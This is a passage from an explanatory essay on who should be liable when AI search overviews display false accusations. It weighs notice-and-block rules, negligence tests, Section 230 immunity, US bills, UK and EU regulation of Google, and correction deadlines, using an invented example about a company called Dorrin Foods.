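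1. R.R. tells the company which statements are false and where anyone can check.
2. An employee searches the named publications and finds that the quotations are not there.
3. The company adds the false claims to a table of statements that its system must not display.
4. Separate software compares each new answer with the table and removes any match. The company does not have to retrain the model.

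The filter would sometimes block a harmless mention of R.R. or miss a reworded accusation. Volokh would require only reasonable steps. A company that took no such steps would be publishing something it knew to be false, so even a public figure could win a libel suit against it. Volokh compares the company to a bookshop, which can be liable for selling a libellous book once it knows what the book contains.

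Henderson and colleagues raise the problem that there is nothing to take down when a model writes a new answer for each person. Blocking a claim also partly solves this problem, but the block has to last. James Keene alleges that Google's false claim about his life sentence came back almost a year after he complained.

Under this rule the operator pays for the second school's cancellation but not the first. It has good reason to handle complaints efficiently but little reason to look for errors itself. People who never learn of a false statement get nothing, which is a serious gap when summaries appear on other people's phones. Volokh thinks liability should sometimes go further, because an AI company, unlike a bookshop, makes the system that produces the falsehood.

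Volokh makes an exception for genuine disputes. If an overview accurately reports a credible source's allegations, the operator should probably not have to investigate them. An overview that read "Auditors are examining whether Dorrin Foods overcharged schools" could stay online even if the company objected. The false claim about the inspection would still have to come down, because no source attributes it to Dorrin Foods.

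*AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (James Madison Institute, 2025), from a Florida think tank, proposes a narrower rule. An AI company would lose Section 230 protection only if the claimant met every condition on a list. The conditions include actual harm and an unreasonable failure to act after notice, with allowance for the company's scale and technical feasibility. Dorrin Foods might meet them for the second cancellation. A private person whose neighbours now think less of them would not meet them without showing a concrete injury.

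### Liability for failing to take reasonable care

Henderson and colleagues prefer a test based on how a company designs its system. The American tests of what a publisher knew fit AI text badly. Under them, a company could protect itself by not finding out what its model writes, and if its staff corrected false answers, a claimant might use the corrections as evidence that the company knew of the problem. Henderson and colleagues would therefore drop the state-of-mind requirement for AI text. A company would be liable only if it had not used standard practices for reducing false statements, and one that followed agreed best practices would have a safe harbour.

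One such practice is for search engines not to use a purely generative tool when they claim to report what is on the internet. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* suggests others, including that an AI company could have its system automatically recheck accusations before displaying them. When Volokh asked ChatGPT for law professors who had been convicted of crimes, it named a professor who had supposedly faced plagiarism allegations. ChatGPT withdrew the claim and apologised when he asked for more detail, but few readers would ask a second time.

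How much care is reasonable? American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of that harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars debate this definition of negligence. It also needs a small adjustment, because few precautions remove a risk completely. The useful comparison is between B and the part of the harm that the precaution would prevent.

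Take an automatic check that compares each accusation with the page cited for it before anyone sees the overview. All the numbers here are invented. Without the check, one in 20,000 overviews that accuse someone costs an innocent person or company business, and the average loss is £5,000. The expected harm per overview is

£5,000 / 20,000 = 25p.

If the check catches 60 per cent of these errors, it prevents 15p of harm. Running it costs 2p, and wrongly withholding 5 per cent of the accurate overviews, each worth 50p to readers, adds 2.5p, so B is 4.5p. That is well below 15p, so an operator without the check was careless and owes Dorrin Foods the full £70,000.

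The same check is not worthwhile for every overview. If an error in a recipe causes a £100 loss once in a million times, the expected harm is a hundredth of a penny, far less than the 2p it costs to check. The operator could limit the check to accusations and other risky subjects, such as medicine.

Small changes in the numbers can reverse the result. If only one in 100,000 accusing overviews caused a loss, the check would prevent 3p of harm and still cost 4.5p. A poor checker also raises the cost. The checker that Agnoli and colleagues used on health overviews failed to recognise about 24 per cent of the statements that people considered supported. If the operator's check withheld accurate overviews at that rate, B would rise to 14p, barely below the benefit. A court would have to estimate all this from incomplete evidence. The published audits do not measure P, because they count unsupported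 claims, most of which probably lost nobody any business.

Under a duty of care, an operator with a good check that happened to miss the Dorrin error would not owe the first £40,000. It would still owe the £30,000, because opening the inspection report takes a few minutes. The duty therefore achieves most of what a notice rule would, and also gives the operator a reason to prevent errors before anyone complains.

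Companies would have to document their care. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* advises them that a detailed audit trail can help establish good faith and human review of sensitive topics can demonstrate diligence. But they might all settle for the same low standard. The *Bolam* rule in English law, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses, partly addresses this risk. Under the rule, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their profession accepts, but the practice must also stand up to logical scrutiny. Operators who all skipped a 4.5p check that prevented 15p of harm might fail the second requirement.

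Victims go without compensation if a careful company could not have prevented the error, or if they cannot afford expert witnesses on software design. In the United States, public figures must also satisfy the constitutional actual malice rule. Henderson and colleagues think the constitutional limits on defamation fit AI systems less well, because the systems have no state of mind. Volokh thinks AI output deserves as much protection as that of The New York Times, since readers benefit from it in the same way. If the Supreme Court took Volokh's view, Congress could not abolish the actual malice rule for AI text by statute. This would not affect Dorrin Foods, which is a private business.

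### Immunity

If the operator is immune, Dorrin Foods bears the whole £70,000. It cannot recover the money from the inspectors, because their report was correct. The operator still has commercial reasons to avoid errors, but those reasons are weak when readers do not notice the errors.

*The Future of Online Expression and Innovation* (Inserra, 2026) defends Section 230 as a cornerstone of online speech. That argument fits the parents' forum in Harwick better than the overview, because no user wrote the overview's sentence about the inspection.

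Henderson and colleagues point out that, under partial immunity, a company may be protected if it copies harmful text word for word but lose that protection if its model rewrites the text to remove the harm. They look for a solution in a less familiar part of Section 230 that protects services when they remove objectionable material in good faith. On their reading, trying to remove false statements should not make a company liable if it would not otherwise be.

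Goldberg thinks Congress may well grant AI companies immunity, because it passed Section 230 after "only a whiff" of liability for internet services and the AI industry has plenty of political influence. He thinks it is more reasonable to fear too little liability than too much. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that no special rule is necessary, because existing defamation law already covers AI text when a company makes design errors or knowingly continues to publish defamatory statements. That may be right in principle, but the law could take a long time to settle. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) notes that courts took more than a decade to define search engines' liability and predicts a similar wait for language models.

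### Bills in the US Congress

Congress could shorten that wait but has not. The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act of 2023 would have made clear that Section 230 does not cover generative AI, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The bill would have removed a defence without creating a new claim, so Dorrin Foods would still have had to win under state defamation law.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025, goes further by treating AI systems as products. According to Mondaq's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*, this would rule out arguments for immunity under Section 230. People could sue developers over a defective design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a product that was unreasonably dangerous. For a design claim, they would have to show that a reasonable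 alternative was feasible. If the bill's definition of harm covers lost contracts, Dorrin Foods could propose the automatic check in the invented example as such an alternative.

wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee, on the day of its introduction, as the latest action. No vote seems to have followed. The bill will lapse in early January 2027, when the present Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

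Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes a third text, the Trump America AI Act. Senator Marsha Blackburn released it on 18 March 2026 as a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, covering AI liability, Section 230 and state regulation. A discussion draft invites comments and has no legal effect.

### What the UK has required of Google

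Other rules do not depend on a lawsuit. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose them on Google because it has designated the company as having "strategic market status" in search. The table is based on the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* of 3 June 2026. "Grounding" means using web pages to write or check an answer.

| Subject | What Google must do |
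|---|---|
| Refusal | Let publishers withhold their pages from the training and grounding of its AI services |
| Retaliation | Not push those pages down in the rest of its search results |
| Attribution | Take reasonable steps to credit content clearly and accurately, with a clear way to reach it |
| Factuality | Publish an explanation of how it ensures and measures the factuality of its AI search features |
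| Data | Give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content in those features |

The requirement covers AI answers that Google shows to people in the UK, and it lasts until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes it. According to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply. It has three more months to provide a control for individual pages. It is not yet publicly known whether Google met the December deadline. Stan (2026) reports in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that Google will offer the controls worldwide.

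The CMA's definition of a publisher includes anyone who puts content on the web, so the *Harwick Courier*, the parents' forum and Dorrin Foods could all withhold their own pages. Google is not allowed to bypass the *Courier*'s refusal by acquiring its article from another source. But if a parent describes the article in their own words on the forum, that description is probably the forum's content, and Google could still use it.

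Dorrin Foods gains much less than the *Courier*. Google must explain how publishers can report inaccurate or missing attribution, which would help the *Courier* if an overview credited it with a false accusation. The CMA gives the subject of the accusation no similar channel. It also sets no target for factuality or deadline for corrections, so Google could comply by explaining how it measures errors, even if it still made many.

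The CMA added two requirements on 17 June. According to *Google Must Give Notice Before Significant Ranking Changes* (Southern, 2026), they cover the portability of search data and the fair ranking of results, including AI Overviews. Fair ranking affects which pages readers find, but it does not guarantee that Google summarises those pages correctly.

### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened a competition investigation into Google on 9 December 2025. It is concerned that Google may have used publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them properly or letting them refuse, according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*. Google risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its global annual revenue, DW reports.

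In September 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's new opt-out. Foo's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* reports that their answers could determine the outcome. The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) adds that the Commission asked whether publishers planned to use the opt-out and which commercial factors mattered to them. A right to refuse does little for a newspaper that depends on the visitors it still gets from AI answers.

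In August a French press association asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews, according to *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 29 October five French publisher groups announced a complaint to the European Commission about the launch of Google's AI features in France that July. They object that publishers have neither transparency nor effective control. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the groups have not published the complaint and that their statement contains no traffic figures, so outsiders cannot yet judge the evidence.

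As of early December 2026, the investigation appears to be continuing without formal charges, and the Commission has no legal deadline for finishing it. Even a complete victory for the publishers might not make summaries more faithful, because Google could pay the *Courier* for its article and still present an open question in it as an accusation.

### Logs and deadlines for corrections

A regulator could do more for Dorrin Foods by requiring operators to keep records of what they displayed. The rule could cover only overviews that accuse a named person or company. For each one, the operator would store the text, the source passages and the number of people who received it. The subject could request a copy, which the operator would provide without revealing who had searched. England allows one year to sue for defamation, so operators there would have to keep these records for at least that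 long.

A deadline for corrections would prevent more harm than a log. Its length should depend on how hard the complaint is to check. If none of the linked pages contains the accusation, an employee can confirm this in minutes, and two working days seems enough to block the claim. Google took 22 days to respond to the Munich publisher's complaint, and then replied with a question. In the Harwick example, a two-day deadline starting on 16 March would have stopped the false claim almost four weeks before the second school saw it. The operator should have more time if the complaint is that the source itself is wrong, and could meanwhile state who made the allegation.

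A fine for missing the deadline would not compensate Dorrin Foods. But the company could use the missed deadline as evidence of carelessness, which would make a claim for the £30,000 much cheaper to bring.

### Would operators withdraw useful summaries?

Volokh supports some liability but takes this objection seriously. In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he explains that an AI company has to pay lawyers and experts even when it wins. Jurors may be poor at telling strong technical evidence from weak, and may decide that any design that allows a false accusation is unreasonable. Companies would then limit what their systems write about real people, and readers would lose accurate information too.

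Another problem is that precautions meant to protect private people could soften an AI system's answers about politicians and other powerful people. A reporter can take extra care over a story about a private person and write more freely about a senator, but an AI system may not reliably tell the two apart.

Volokh replies that other industries face the same risk. American law does not exempt the makers of driverless cars, and the threat of liability pushes companies towards safer designs. Volokh concedes that a car crash is worse than a damaged reputation and calls negligence liability for AI libel "a hard call".

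Withholding a summary also does fairly little harm in ordinary search, because the links remain. Agarwal and Sen's participants were just as satisfied without overviews, and a parent who got no overview about Dorrin Foods could still open the *Courier*'s article. This argument is weaker for a chatbot that offers no list of results, or for a patient who cannot understand the medical pages behind a summary.

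### Could people have true criticism removed?

A notice rule is easy to abuse. If an operator has to spend £100 to review a complaint but almost nothing to block a sentence, it will be tempted to block whatever anyone complains about. Henderson and colleagues point to copyright law, where people have misused a similar procedure. They also cite research showing that some people invented lawsuits and court judgments to persuade internet companies to remove information they disliked. Dorrin Foods could attach a genuine inspection report to its letter and demand that the operator remove every mention of the auditors as well.

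Good rules can reduce this danger. A complainant should have to identify the exact sentence, and the operator should compare it with the linked pages before acting. The remedy should cover only what is false. In this case the operator would delete the claim about a failed inspection and change "overcharged" to "auditors are examining whether it overcharged". Parents have good reason to know about the audit. The operator could also tell the *Courier* about any complaint that disputes the newspaper's reporting, since the newspaper has a stronger interest in defending the article. Penalties for forged evidence would deter some of the worst abuse.

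These safeguards make each complaint more expensive to handle, and some operators would still find it easier to delete the claim. Regulators could watch for this by requiring operators to report how many claims they blocked and letting researchers check a sample. If many of the blocked claims matched reliable sources, the rule would need changing.

### Could small services comply?

Volokh worries that large companies could afford liability but newcomers could not. In 2023 OpenAI appeared to have more than $10 billion in funding, enough to hire the best lawyers and pay occasional damages. A small rival might not be able to buy insurance. Strict rules could then leave readers dependent on the companies whose summaries already reach the most people.

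A smaller service would spend less on running checks. At the invented price of 2p a check, a service that produces 10,000 overviews a year that accuse someone would pay £200. But building the checker and defending a lawsuit cost much the same for a small company as for a large one. A safe harbour like the one Henderson and colleagues suggest would help newcomers, who could adopt an approved checker instead of paying experts to defend their own design.

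Lawmakers can also reserve the most expensive duties for the largest companies. The CMA's requirements apply only to Google, and a duty to keep detailed logs could begin above a certain number of users. But companies of every size should take basic care, such as opening a letter and reading the name on an inspection report. Even a two-person company can do that, and Dorrin Foods loses the same £30,000 whichever service displays the false claim.
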